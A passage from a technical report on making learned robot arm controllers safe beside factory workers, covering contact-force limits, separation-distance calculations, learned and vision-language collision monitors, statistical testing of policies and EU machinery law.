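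In Contact Harness, the controller reports after each command which positions it accepted and where the arm ended up. The vision-language model can use this report to infer that something blocked the movement, whereas a VLA without one has to infer the blockage from the image. The report may be one reason why the force limit reduced Contact Harness's performance so little. However, inserting a connector with a real arm took more than six minutes on average, about 90% of which was spent on observation and reasoning.

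The tests of CompliantVLA-adaptor suggest that a strict force limit can end many runs. Under a rule that stopped the run when the force exceeded 30 N, the VLAs without the adaptor succeeded in fewer than 10% of runs and failed every run of some tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that force violations often ended the runs, especially with drawers and plugs. These results apply to protective stops, not to softer controllers that reduce the force.

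Softening an arm can also make it worse at its task. In the comparison by Shan and colleagues, π0.5 wrote a legible word in five of ten runs, and the adaptor in none. The softer arm may have pressed the pen too weakly or drifted off the line, but they did not test the cause. Their insertion task needed a steady push of more than 15 N, and neither π0.5 nor the adaptor completed it.

Many assembly tasks need far less force than the limits for people allow. On a real arm, Shan and colleagues inserted 15 types of connector, from USB plugs to power cables, in 136 of 150 trials. The typical peak force was between 15 and 24 N, depending on the connector, which is below even the 57 N limit for the exposed gripper edge. For such tasks, speed limits will slow production more than force limits will.

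Other tasks, such as closing a lid that needs 150 N, require more force than the limit for a pinned hand, and retraining can't change that. The engineer can use a lid that closes more easily, or have a separate press close it behind a guard with openings too narrow for fingers. If the arm has to close the lid, it must push only when nobody is within its reach.

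## Slowing or stopping the robot before a person is reached

Speed and separation monitoring can also protect the worker by stopping the arm before anybody touches it. While nobody is near, no contact limit applies, and the arm in the example cell could run at 1 m/s instead of the 0.17 m/s allowed where it could pin a hand. A sensor must detect the worker early enough for the arm to stop in time, and ISO's formula for the protective separation distance shows how early that is.

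### The separation distance term by term

The formula adds up everything that can shrink the gap between the robot and a person before the arm stands still:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, T_r the reaction time, T_s the braking time and B the braking distance. C is the intrusion allowance, the distance a body part can move into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) lists the same terms and gives 1.6 m/s, a walking pace, as the default for v_h.

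The table applies the formula to the example cell at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and constant deceleration over 0.3 s. The last two terms use values chosen for a factory cell in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The last column is for a cell where only the policy reacts to people.

| Term | What it covers | A sensor stops the arm (m) | Only the policy reacts (m) |
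|---|---|---|---|
| v_h × (T_r + T_s) | the person's approach | 0.64 | 2.24 |
| v_r × T_r | the arm's travel before it brakes | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| B | the arm's travel while it brakes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | intrusion before detection | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Z | measurement errors | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| S | total | 1.15 | 3.75 |

With a sensor, more than half of the 1.15 m is the distance the person covers while approaching. Slowing the arm therefore helps mainly because a slower arm stops sooner. The distance is 0.75 m at 0.5 m/s and still 0.52 m at 0.17 m/s. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 m for a small UR3 arm at 0.5 m/s, which agrees well with the 0.75 m. However, it measures from the robot's base, whereas ISO's definition covers any moving hazardous part, so an outstretched arm would be closer to the person than the calculation allows.

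The reaction time has to include the sensor's delay. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts the time to collect and process data about the worker as well as the time to trigger the stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, leaves out the sensor's delay when it calculates how far a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s must stay from a person. Its reaction time of 4 milliseconds covers only two cycles of the robot's control loop, and the resulting distance is 0.236 m, before adding allowances for intrusion into the sensing field and for error in the person's position. A sensor that needs another 0.1 s would add 0.66 m. The survey's stopping distance of 5 cm also looks wrong, because braking evenly from 5 m/s in the stated 0.1 s takes 25 cm.

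### When only the policy reacts

A VLA that relies on its own cameras to stop for a worker can need more clearance than most workbenches have. In the last column of the table, the policy plays a whole one-second chunk before it uses a new image, and the network takes another 0.1 s to compute the next chunk. The arm then needs 3.75 m of clearance, but the worker in the example cell stands right beside it. Playing only half of each chunk reduces the distance to 2.45 m.

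Even these distances are sufficient only if the policy recognises the worker and responds correctly every time, and the formula has no term for a failure to detect someone. A separate sensor connected directly to the safety controller must therefore trigger the stop without going through the policy.

Teaching a policy to react to people is still worthwhile, because a policy that waits or steers around a worker triggers fewer protective stops. *HARP-Bench* (2026) trains and tests policies in simulated scenes where a person acts during the run. It has 300 scripted demonstrations for each of 37 tasks, including ten tasks with interruptions and ten in which a person is simply present.

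*GenerativeMPC* (2026), a control system for a mobile robot with two arms, uses a vision-language model to describe the scene and flag whether a person is in it, but uses a lidar (a laser distance sensor) to measure how far away the person is. When the robot is within 1.5 m of a detected person, a separate governor caps its commanded speed at 0.10 m/s. If that governor relies on the model's flag, the robot won't slow down for a person the model misses, so the lidar alone should be able to trigger the governor.

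A model that sets the robot's speed needs the same kind of cap, because a separation distance is valid only up to a speed that the safety controller enforces. Jing and colleagues use GPT-4o to choose a speed multiplier between 0.75 and 1.5 for about the next two seconds. Their prompt bases the speed on the phase of the task and includes the instruction "When unsure, prefer the FASTER option." That is sensible for productivity, but if the base speed is 1 m/s, a multiplier of 1.5 increases the separation distance needed in the example cell from 1.15 m to 1.63 m.

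### Zones, and what a stop costs

Most cells use zones instead of calculating the distance continuously. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is far away, slows down when they enter a middle zone and stops when they enter the innermost one. A person standing on a boundary could make the robot speed up and slow down repeatedly. *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays* (2019) therefore adds a recovery distance that the person must also clear before the robot returns to normal speed.

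*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studied two working cells with safety laser scanners. A large protective field, the zone in which a person's presence stops the robot, lets the robot move fast. But people walking past keep entering it and stopping the robot, so a larger field doesn't always increase production. A small field causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder, and heavy arms can't brake much harder.

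Bajrami and colleagues put a camera in each of two cells, recorded where people walked over several shifts, and replayed the recordings against different field sizes. The method recommends the field with the least total time lost to stops and slow running. In one cell, this cut the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by 9% on average over the two cells. They acknowledge that two cells are too few to generalise from, and they found no other companies willing to take part. The two companies that did were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

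After a stop, a learned policy may fail to finish the task when it restarts, so the cell loses the part or needs an operator, in addition to the lost time. This is a reason to choose a smaller field and a lower speed.

### What a learned policy changes

For a fixed program, an engineer can measure the stopping distance along the path. *Safe physical HRI*, for instance, used the highest speed that the robot reached during its normal movement. A learned policy has no fixed path, so, as with effective mass, the engineer has to use the worst case, which is the longest stopping distance for any posture, load and speed that the safety controller permits.

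The zone also has to start from the edge of the permitted space, not from the recorded path. Suppose a fixed program keeps the gripper at least 40 cm from the front edge of the bench, but the safety controller would let a policy move it up to that edge. The zone must then extend 40 cm further into the room for the policy, unless the engineer tightens the space limit. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires the instruction handbook to state stopping distances for separation monitoring. For a learned policy, a distance measured on sample runs would not be enough.

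Restarting after a stop is also difficult. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that a robot can resume once the person has moved far enough away, provided the cell continuously measures the person's position. A fixed program then continues along its path, but a policy may have only an image of an arm standing still halfway to the tray, perhaps with the tray in a new place. If no demonstration contained such a pause, the policy's next movement is hard to predict. The controller should at least discard the rest of the old action chunk and reset the target to the arm's actual position. Otherwise an impedance controller, which acts like a spring between the arm and its target, pulls the arm forward as soon as the stop ends. Making the first movement after each stop slow would add some safety margin.

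*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) notes that some tasks need contact, which separation monitoring rules out. If a worker takes a cup from the gripper, an arm under separation monitoring has to stop before the worker's hand arrives. This can work for a simple handover, although the gripper still has to open and the worker has to reach a robot that has stopped early. If the robot has to move while both are holding the object, the cell needs force limiting for that part of the task.

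### The Neuromeka factory trial

Kim and colleagues at Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, ran their cell on the company's motor production line. Two arms inserted three cables into each motor and soldered them. The system made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence, and 322 of the 324 solder joints were good. It took 159 seconds per motor, excluding safety pauses, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers.

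Learned controllers grasped the motors, inserted the cables and guided the soldering iron, while a conventional program set the order of steps and handled the structured movements. The program records which step comes next, which probably makes restarts easier. In separate tests of the individual tasks, the VLA π0.5 did worse than these specialised controllers. The trial shows that a cell with learned parts can run beside workers for several hours, but it is weak evidence that a VLA controlling a whole task could do the same.

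A learned 3D monitor used a lidar in the corner of the cell to detect people. Ten times a second, a neural network estimated which 5 cm cubes of the surrounding space contained something other than the robot. The stop zone covered the robot's working area, and a slow-down zone extended 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. The robot stopped if the network estimated that more than 0.1% of the stop zone was occupied, and slowed to 70% of its normal speed if more than 0.1% of the slow-down zone was. Based on the published dimensions, the stop zone contains about 8,900 cubes, so nine occupied cubes trigger a stop, and a single hand reaching in could come close to that number.

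The network learned to recognise obstacles mostly from simulated boxes that moved at random. Its real training data, less than eight minutes of lidar recordings, contained no people. Kim and colleagues do not report how often the monitor missed a person. Workers came to load or unload parts roughly every 12 to 15 minutes, or about 21 to 26 times during the run. Even if the monitor had detected a person on all of 25 visits, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in nine, with 95% confidence.

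Kim and colleagues recorded ten production cycles with workers present and replayed them with different safety rules. Their monitor added 9% to production time, compared with 23% for a simple rule that stopped the robot whenever the lidar registered anything within 20 cm of the table. A version with stop zones that grew and shrank with each arm segment's speed added 11%, but this result depends on optimistic settings. They assumed that the robot stops within 0.01 s, compared with 0.3 s in the example cell. They also assumed a reaction time of 0.1 s, which covers one full cycle of the monitor but leaves no time for the lidar's delay.

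Their supplementary analysis compares the robot's energy in the slow-down zone with published energy limits for each body part. The faster arm had 0.295 joules of energy. The last column below scales this energy to full speed, since energy grows with the square of speed.

| Body part | Limit (J) | Share of limit at 70% speed | Share of limit at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 | 268% | 547% |
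| Hand | 0.49 | 60% | 123% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 | 23% | 46% |
| Upper arm | 1.50 | 20% | 40% |
| Chest | 1.60 | 18% | 38% |

At 70% speed, the arm stays below the limits for the hand, arms and chest. Kim and colleagues regard contact with the face as unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, and they calculate that slowing to about 43% of full speed would also meet the limit for the face. At full speed, the energy would exceed the hand limit by about a fifth, so the arm could hit a hand that the monitor misses with more energy than the limit allows. The analysis covers only blunt contact with a body part that can move away. In the example cell, the force on a pinned hand reaches 140 N after the hand absorbs 0.13 joules. The analysis also leaves out the heat of the soldering iron that one of the arms carries.

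Kim and colleagues accurately describe the monitor as a "research prototype rather than a certified industrial safety system". Their results are good evidence that 3D monitoring improves productivity, but they do not show that the monitor could replace a safety-rated sensor.

### Vision-language models as collision monitors

General vision-language models can recognise people without special training, which might make them better at monitoring a robot for collisions. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested them with TouchSafeBench, a benchmark built from 2,940 simulated episodes in homes. In these episodes, a mobile robot either follows a walking person or moves objects in the same rooms as the person. In one task, the models received three moments from each clip and had to classify the robot as safe, touching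 the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, they had to predict a collision up to about a second ahead. Each task had 450 clips, split evenly between the three answers.

The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model scores high only if it finds most cases of each class and rarely reports a class wrongly. One human expert answered some of the same clips.

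| Task | Best model score | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the present state | 56.2 (GPT-5.5) | 74.1 |
| Warn of a collision | 51.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 75.3 |

The models warned of only 57% of imminent collisions with the person, averaged over models and types of image. They also raised many false alarms when the robot and person were within 1.5 m of each other but did not collide. With all camera views, GPT-5.5 raised an alarm in 74% of these near misses, compared with 22% for the human. In the example cell, where the worker is nearly always that close, a monitor like this would stop the arm most of the time and still miss some collisions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics, reduced the false alarms to 14% with coloured depth images, but its score for warnings was only 38.0.

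Wang and colleagues repeated part of the test on real recordings of a mobile robot among walking people. GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether the robot and a person were too close in 52% of clips, no better than chance, and its distance estimates barely matched the motion-capture measurements. The use of simulated images therefore doesn't fully explain the errors.

The benchmark is limited as evidence for a workbench because the robot is mobile, the clips are short, the models receive no readings from the robot's joints, and the human score comes from one person. That person also found it hard to tell when the robot was touching furniture, so some of the difficulty lies in the images. Newer models may be more accurate, but every extra second a model takes to answer still adds 2.6 m to the separation distance when the robot moves at 1 m/s.

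### Certified scanners and 3D safety sensors

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat area and detects anything that enters it. It doesn't identify people, so it can't mistake a worker for something harmless. It is also safety-rated, which any sensor used for separation monitoring must be. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard makes this link between separation monitoring and functional safety more explicit than the 2016 specification did.

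The scanner monitors only one plane. If it scans near the floor, it detects feet, and a hand can be most of a metre ahead of the feet. Accounting for this reach raises the intrusion allowance from 0.21 to 0.85 m and the distance in the example cell from 1.15 to 1.79 m, close to the 1.744 m in the cell that Bajrami and colleagues studied. A 3D safety sensor can detect the hand, which allows a smaller zone, but the robot's arm or a stack of trays can block its view. Neuromeka's network was meant to solve the problems of blocked views and false alarms.

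Bajrami and colleagues kept their learned camera system out of the safety chain. It only proposes a field size, which a safety engineer reviews, so its errors can lead to a poor proposal but can't disable a stop. The companies insisted on this before allowing the system into their cells. A learned monitor could also slow the robot before a person reaches the scanner's field, as long as it can never raise the speed or cancel a stop. But the cell would still have all of the scanner's stops, so it would not gain most of the time that Neuromeka's monitor saved.

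### Switching between separation and force limiting

Separation monitoring alone would keep the example arm standing still for much of the shift, and force limiting alone would keep it slow even when the worker has left. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) expresses both as limits on the robot's speed, which makes them easy to combine. Solving the separation formula for the robot's speed gives the highest speed at which the arm can still stop in time:

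v = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (S − C − Z)) − a × T_r − v_h

where a is the braking deceleration, 3.3 m/s² in the example cell, and S is the current distance to the worker. Since either way of working protects the worker on its own, the arm can use the higher of the two limits. The contact limits in the table are the earlier ones of 0.17 m/s near the trays, where the gripper could pin a hand, and 0.65 m/s well above them.

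| Distance to the worker (m) | Separation limit (m/s) | Combined, near the trays (m/s) | Combined, well above the trays (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The combined cell never has to stop just because the worker is close, and it reaches 1 m/s as soon as the worker steps back. It could do slightly better, because an arm moving at 1 m/s well above the trays only has to slow to 0.65 m/s before contact, which needs 0.78 m instead of the 1.15 m for a full stop. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes methods that go further by calculating every position the robot and the person could reach. These methods allow the robot to keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, but they need continuous measurements of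 the person's pose, so a safety-rated version would need a safety-rated way to measure it.

The separation formula, however, assumes the worker approaches at 1.6 m/s, while the contact limit of 0.65 m/s assumes the worker is standing still. Someone who walked at 1.6 m/s into an arm moving at 0.65 m/s would meet it at 2.25 m/s, about three and a half times the limit for the chest. The bench prevents most such collisions by stopping the worker's body before it reaches the arm, but a hand can still reach in. If the contact limit is instead the 0.25 m/s calculated earlier for a worker who reaches in at 1 m/s, the separation limit permits the higher speed beyond about 0.58 m.

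## Testing the finished cell and deciding whether it passes

The speed limits for the example cell come from a model, and the four arms that Kirschner and colleagues tested all pressed harder near the base than the model predicts. An integrator therefore has to measure the contact forces in the finished cell before anyone works beside it. Safety engineers have an established procedure for this, but it assumes the robot repeats a path they know in advance.

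### The usual procedure

The procedure starts with a list of contacts that could reasonably happen. In the typical cases DGUV gives, a worker may reach in, on purpose or by reflex, lean over to watch, clear a fault or pick up a fallen part, or the arm, tool or workpiece may bump into the worker. For each case, the integrator decides which body part the robot could touch and whether it could clamp that part. If clamping is unavoidable, it should affect only the hands and arms. In a well-planned cell, the integrator can then measure just a few selected contacts. In the example cell, these would include the gripper coming down on a hand at the rim of a tray and the arm sweeping into a forearm.

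The integrator then chooses the points and postures to measure. If the robot runs a fixed program, these are the places on the path where the arm moves fastest, where its posture gives it the largest effective mass, or where a sharp edge faces the direction of motion.

The measuring device is a force sensor behind a spring and a rubber pad. The spring imitates the stiffness of the body part, for example 75 N/mm for a hand and 25 N/mm for the chest. The pad imitates soft tissue, and DGUV's pads range from a firm one 7 mm thick to a very soft one 21 mm thick for the abdomen. The device must also measure pressure, in the same test or a second one. If the arm cannot reach the head or neck, DGUV considers the 75 N/mm spring sufficient for every body part, because changing the spring changed the measured forces only slightly in practice. Such a small change is plausible for a steady push, where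 the controller sets the force. For an impact, ISO's model predicts 73% more force with the hand's spring than with the chest's, so using the stiffer spring everywhere is a cautious choice.

The device has to record at least 1,000 readings a second. The force on a pinned hand in the example cell peaks after about 17 milliseconds, so at that rate the device takes about 17 readings before the peak.

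For a clamping contact, the integrator compares the lasting force and pressure with the clamping limits, and any short peak with the limits for a short impact. For a bump in free space, the integrator checks only the peak. If a contact fails, DGUV's first remedy is to lower the robot's safety-rated force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator has to change the design, for example by adding padding or a larger contact surface.

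The integrator then documents the result. According to DGUV, the integrator must give the buyer the operating instructions, the force and pressure limits for each expected contact, and a declaration of conformity, in which the integrator states that the cell meets EU law. The integrator does not have to hand over the risk assessment. DGUV also calls for a yearly inspection, with at least a visual check and a function test, because worn joints and brakes can change the forces.

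In the United States, the Robotic Industries Association's *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018) covers the same topic. It is a technical report, which gives guidance but is not a standard. It describes the device, the number of tests, the test speed and the records to keep, and an annex explains when to test again. The report leaves out forces that come from the person's own movement, so a passing result does not cover a worker who reaches quickly towards the arm. ISO has a separate document on test methods, ISO/PAS 5672. According to an interview published by the safety sensor maker SICK, *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), the new ISO 10218 itself defines how to measure the limits.

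### What the device would read in the example cell

DGUV requires the integrator to fix the device in place, even to test a bump in free space, because otherwise the readings are hard to reproduce. A fixed device cannot move away as a free hand would. The next table shows what ISO's model predicts for the example cell, with an effective mass of 9 kg, at the two speed limits calculated earlier for a worker standing still.

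| Contact | Speed (m/s) | Spring (N/mm) | Predicted peak (N) | Limit for a short peak (N) | Highest speed that passes (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand pinned at the tray | 0.17 | 75 | 140 | 280 | 0.34 |
| Hand hit well above the trays | 0.65 | 75 | 534 | 280 | 0.34 |
| Forearm hit well above the trays | 0.65 | 40 | 390 | 320 | 0.53 |
| Chest hit well above the trays | 0.65 | 25 | 308 | 280 | 0.59 |

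Near the trays, the arm may pass the test at more than the calculated 0.17 m/s, because the calculation applied the clamping limit of 140 N to the first peak, and DGUV allows that peak to reach 280 N. How much faster it can move depends on the arm. In tests by Kirschner and colleagues, the Techman arm pressed about 1.65 times as hard as the formula predicts. An arm like that would produce a peak of about 231 N at 0.17 m/s and reach 280 N at about 0.21 m/s. The force that remains after the peak must still fall below 140 N.

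Well above the trays, the cell fails at 0.65 m/s with every spring, although ISO's formula allows that speed for a person who can recoil. The formula predicts 134 N on a free hand at that speed, a quarter of the 534 N on the fixed device. An integrator could convert the device's reading to a free-hand force, but should agree on this with the inspector before testing. Without the conversion, the arm has to slow to about 0.34 m/s in that zone, and moving a cup to the tray takes 3.2 seconds instead of 2.5.

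### Where a learned policy breaks the procedure

The integrator of a fixed program can find the worst point on the robot's path and measure the contact force there. A learned policy has no fixed worst point, because its motion can change from run to run even when the instruction and the object stay the same. If an integrator records 50 runs and measures the force at the fastest moment, the test covers only one of those 50 paths. The next run may bring the arm closer to its base, where it presses harder.

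Program changes are also harder to recognise with a learned policy. DGUV lists a change of program among the reasons to measure the contact forces again. Loading new weights into the network counts as such a change, but rewording the instruction, using an unfamiliar cup or changing the lighting can also alter the motion. A company that retrains its policy every week would have to repeat the measurements every week.

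The integrator can test the policy itself by running it many times and counting how often it exceeds a limit. Alternatively, the integrator can test the limits that the safety controller enforces, at the worst speed, posture and load they permit, and assume that the policy may command anything within them.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the policy exceeds a force limit in a fraction p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row stay below the limit is

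(1 − p)ⁿ

When p equals 3/n, this chance is about 5%. After n runs without a violation, the integrator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. The next table applies this bound to the example cell, assuming the arm places a cup every ten seconds, or 2,880 times in an eight-hour shift.

| Runs without a violation | Testing time | The true rate could still be | Violations per shift at that rate |
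|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 minutes | 1% | 29 |
| 3,000 | 8.3 hours | 0.1% | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 83 hours | 0.01% | 0.3 |
| 1.08 billion | 3 million hours | 0.0000003% | 0.000008 |

The last row corresponds to performance level d in ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 divides robots into two classes. Class I covers arms of at most 10 kg that push with no more than 50 N and move no faster than 0.25 m/s, and these need only level b. Every other robot, including the 16 kg arm in the example cell, is in Class II and needs level d for its own safety functions. Level b allows ten dangerous failures in a million hours, and showing that a policy meets even that level would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of running without a violation.

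A thousand simulated cells running in real time could complete three million hours in about four months. The result would hold only for the simulated scenes, and it would apply to a real cell only if the rate measured in simulation were the same on a real arm with people nearby.

Engineers do not run a laser scanner for three million hours either. They calculate its performance level from the failure rates of its parts, its layout and how well it detects its own faults. DGUV also requires a category 3 layout, in which a single fault must not disable the safety function. This method works because parts wear out or break at measured rates. But if a neural network misjudges a certain scene, it will probably misjudge similar scenes too, and no list of parts gives the rate of these errors. Until engineers have another method, they have to count the network's failures.

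A second, stronger objection is that only runs with a hand in the way matter, because a policy that presses too hard on an empty tray harms nobody. Suppose a hand lies under the gripper once per eight-hour shift. To cause less than one harmful contact in a million hours, the policy would have to fail in fewer than 8 of every million of these encounters. The integrator could show this with 375,000 trials on a dummy hand without a violation, which would take about six weeks round the clock at ten seconds per trial.

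Running that many trials is expensive but possible. The result would be valid only if the dummy looks like a worker's hand in the camera images, the trials cover the ways hands actually appear, and one hand per shift is the right estimate. Six weeks of trials in one room, with one dummy and the same lamps, provide much less evidence than the formula implies, because the runs are not independent. The count would also restart at zero each time the policy is retrained.

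The same arithmetic applies to a learned detector that stops the robot when a person approaches. With five visits an hour, the detector would have to miss fewer than one visit in five million to meet level d. To show this, the integrator would need 15 million recorded visits without a miss, while the factory trial at Neuromeka had about 25 visits.

Sampling is much better for rejecting a policy than for approving one. If a policy exceeds the limit in 1% of its runs, 300 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If contact forces exceed 200 N as often as Fan and colleagues found, a few dozen runs would usually be enough to show it.

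### Testing the limits instead of the policy

The alternative is to leave the policy out of the safety argument. DGUV's rule for ordinary robots already supports this approach, because it doesn't let the integrator count any limit on force or speed that is not a safety function. The integrator has to switch such limits off for the measurement or assume the highest force and speed the robot can reach without them. For a learned policy, this excludes everything the network was trained to do, the motion controller's cap on the gap between arm and target, and any speed chosen by a language model.

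In practice, the integrator writes a test program that behaves worse than any policy should. In the example cell it would:

- drive the arm into the device at the highest speed the safety controller permits, at tray height, close to the base, at full reach and in between;
- use the heaviest cup and the hardest surface or edge that could touch a person;
- set the target far below the device, at the controller's highest stiffness, so that the arm keeps pushing after the impact;
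- try to leave the permitted space with the gripper and with the elbow, and to exceed each speed zone.

Six positions, two contact surfaces and three repetitions make 36 measurements, which take three hours at five minutes each. If the force and pressure stay below the limits every time, the result covers any motion that the policy could produce within the same limits, except in postures between the tested ones. To reduce that gap, the integrator can measure more points near the highest reading.

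The cell runs more slowly because it has to stay within the speed limit for the worst posture, even if the policy would have made only gentle contact. An integrator can recover some of the lost speed by using safety-rated space limits to exclude the worst postures, which is usually cheaper than collecting statistical evidence about the policy.

This approach also assumes that the safety controller has the required performance level, that nothing on the policy's computer can alter the controller's settings, and that the list of contacts is complete. A test with blunt surfaces doesn't cover a knife that the policy picks up from a neighbouring bench, so the integrator has to control which objects are within the arm's reach.

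### What to learn from running the policy

The integrator should still run the policy many times to find out whether protective stops are rare enough for the cell to be usable. If the safety controller intervenes in 12 of 1,000 runs, the best estimate of the stop rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%. In a shift of 2,880 cups, that means 18 to 60 stops. If a worker needs half a minute to clear each one, the cell loses 9 to 30 minutes a shift.

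Frequent stops are also a safety problem, because workers bypass safeguards that keep interrupting them. SICK's interview lists fewer incentives to tamper with safeguards among the benefits of good protection. Workers may switch off the scanner in a cell that stops 60 times a shift, so a developer should slow the policy's commands or retrain it before the cell goes into service.

The recordings can also show where the arm stalls, whether it pushes repeatedly against the same obstacle, what it does after a restart, and how close its usual speed comes to the limit. They may include contacts missing from the original list, but the integrator should not remove a listed contact just because it never occurred in the recordings.

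### Which changes need a new measurement

Testing the enforced limits also makes changes easier to judge. The table compares the two approaches for the example cell.

| Change | If the cell relies on the policy's tested behaviour | If the cell relies on enforced limits |
|---|---|---|
| New network weights | Repeat all runs | Keep the force results, count the stops again |
| New wording of the instruction | Repeat all runs | Keep the force results |
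| Faster playback of the policy | Repeat all runs | Keep the force results, count the stops again |
| Heavier cup | Repeat all runs | Measure force again if it exceeds the tested load |
| Object with a harder or sharper edge | Repeat all runs | Measure pressure again |
| New fingertips or gripper | Repeat all runs | Measure force and pressure again, also between the jaws |
| Higher safety-rated speed or force setting | Repeat all runs | Measure force and pressure again |
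| Repair, crash or worn brakes | Repeat a sample | Repeat reference measurements |

New weights still change the application, so somebody has to review the risk assessment. The reviewer can conclude that the force measurements remain valid because the worst case is the same. An inspector who reads DGUV's advice on program changes literally may disagree. Repeating the few highest measurements takes less than an hour and would probably resolve the disagreement.

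According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new ISO 10218-1 contains rules for setting safety parameters, including checksums and identifiers. A checksum is a short code computed from the settings, and it changes when any setting does. If the checksum after retraining matches the one in the test report, the enforced limits are the ones the integrator measured.

### European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), from the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that there is no transition period. As of December 2026, the directive still applies, but a cell that its maker first puts into service in February 2027 will have to meet the new rules. *Mähroboter*, an article about robot mowers in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reports that machines already on sale before 20 January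 2027 may still be sold.

For learned policies, the most important question is whether the network performs a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised under EU law. One category covers safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". Gowling WLG adds that another covers machines with such systems built in. The manufacturer of a learned person detector that triggers the stop would therefore need a notified body to assess it.

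A VLA that only moves cups does not perform a safety function, but it would if the risk assessment relied on it to avoid people or to press gently. The choice between the two test methods therefore has legal consequences. An integrator who argues that the policy itself, rather than the robot's safety controller, keeps the force down is relying on a learned safety function and takes on all the duties that follow.

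Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation also covers control systems with self-evolving behaviour, whether or not they perform a safety function. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Safety-rated space limits are the obvious way to meet the first requirement. Software that ensures a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could be hazardous.

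Where relevant, such a machine must also communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. A subgoal plan such as "put the cup in the tray" could help meet this requirement. It would not help meet the separate requirement to prevent contacts that could lead to accidents, because it does not specify force or speed.

It is unclear whether a network that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving, which is not among the 38 terms the regulation defines. Cristal Standards (2025), in a blog post, argues that it does count, because the behaviour comes from training even if the weights no longer change. Gowling WLG describes the rules in terms of systems that adapt during operation, which suggests a narrower reading. Neither is official guidance. Treating the network as self-evolving is the cautious choice and adds little work here, since a cell with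 enforced limits on space and speed would meet most of these requirements anyway.

The regulation defines a substantial modification more narrowly than DGUV defines a reason to measure again. The definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require new guards, protective devices, or measures for stability or strength. Retraining that the manufacturer planned, within unchanged limits, does not fit this definition, but giving the arm a blade probably does. According to SICK's interview, the operator has to carry out a new conformity assessment for the CE mark after a significant change.

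### The AI Act and machinery

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply directly to machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of a package to simplify the AI rules, changed that. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment also clarifies which AI systems count as safety components. A system whose only purpose is automation or better performance does not fulfil a safety function, even if it is built into a regulated product. But the new definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A VLA that drives an arm without enforced limits could therefore count as a safety component, because a wrong command could injure someone. That argument is much weaker if the safety controller holds every command within tested limits.

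In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation criticises the change. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and never brakes, and warns of two years without binding rules made for AI in machines. Its concern about what the future rules will contain is reasonable, since nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer them. Its claim about the gap is weaker, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then even without the move. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require an independent assessment of learned safety components, although it has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data.

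### The status of the standards

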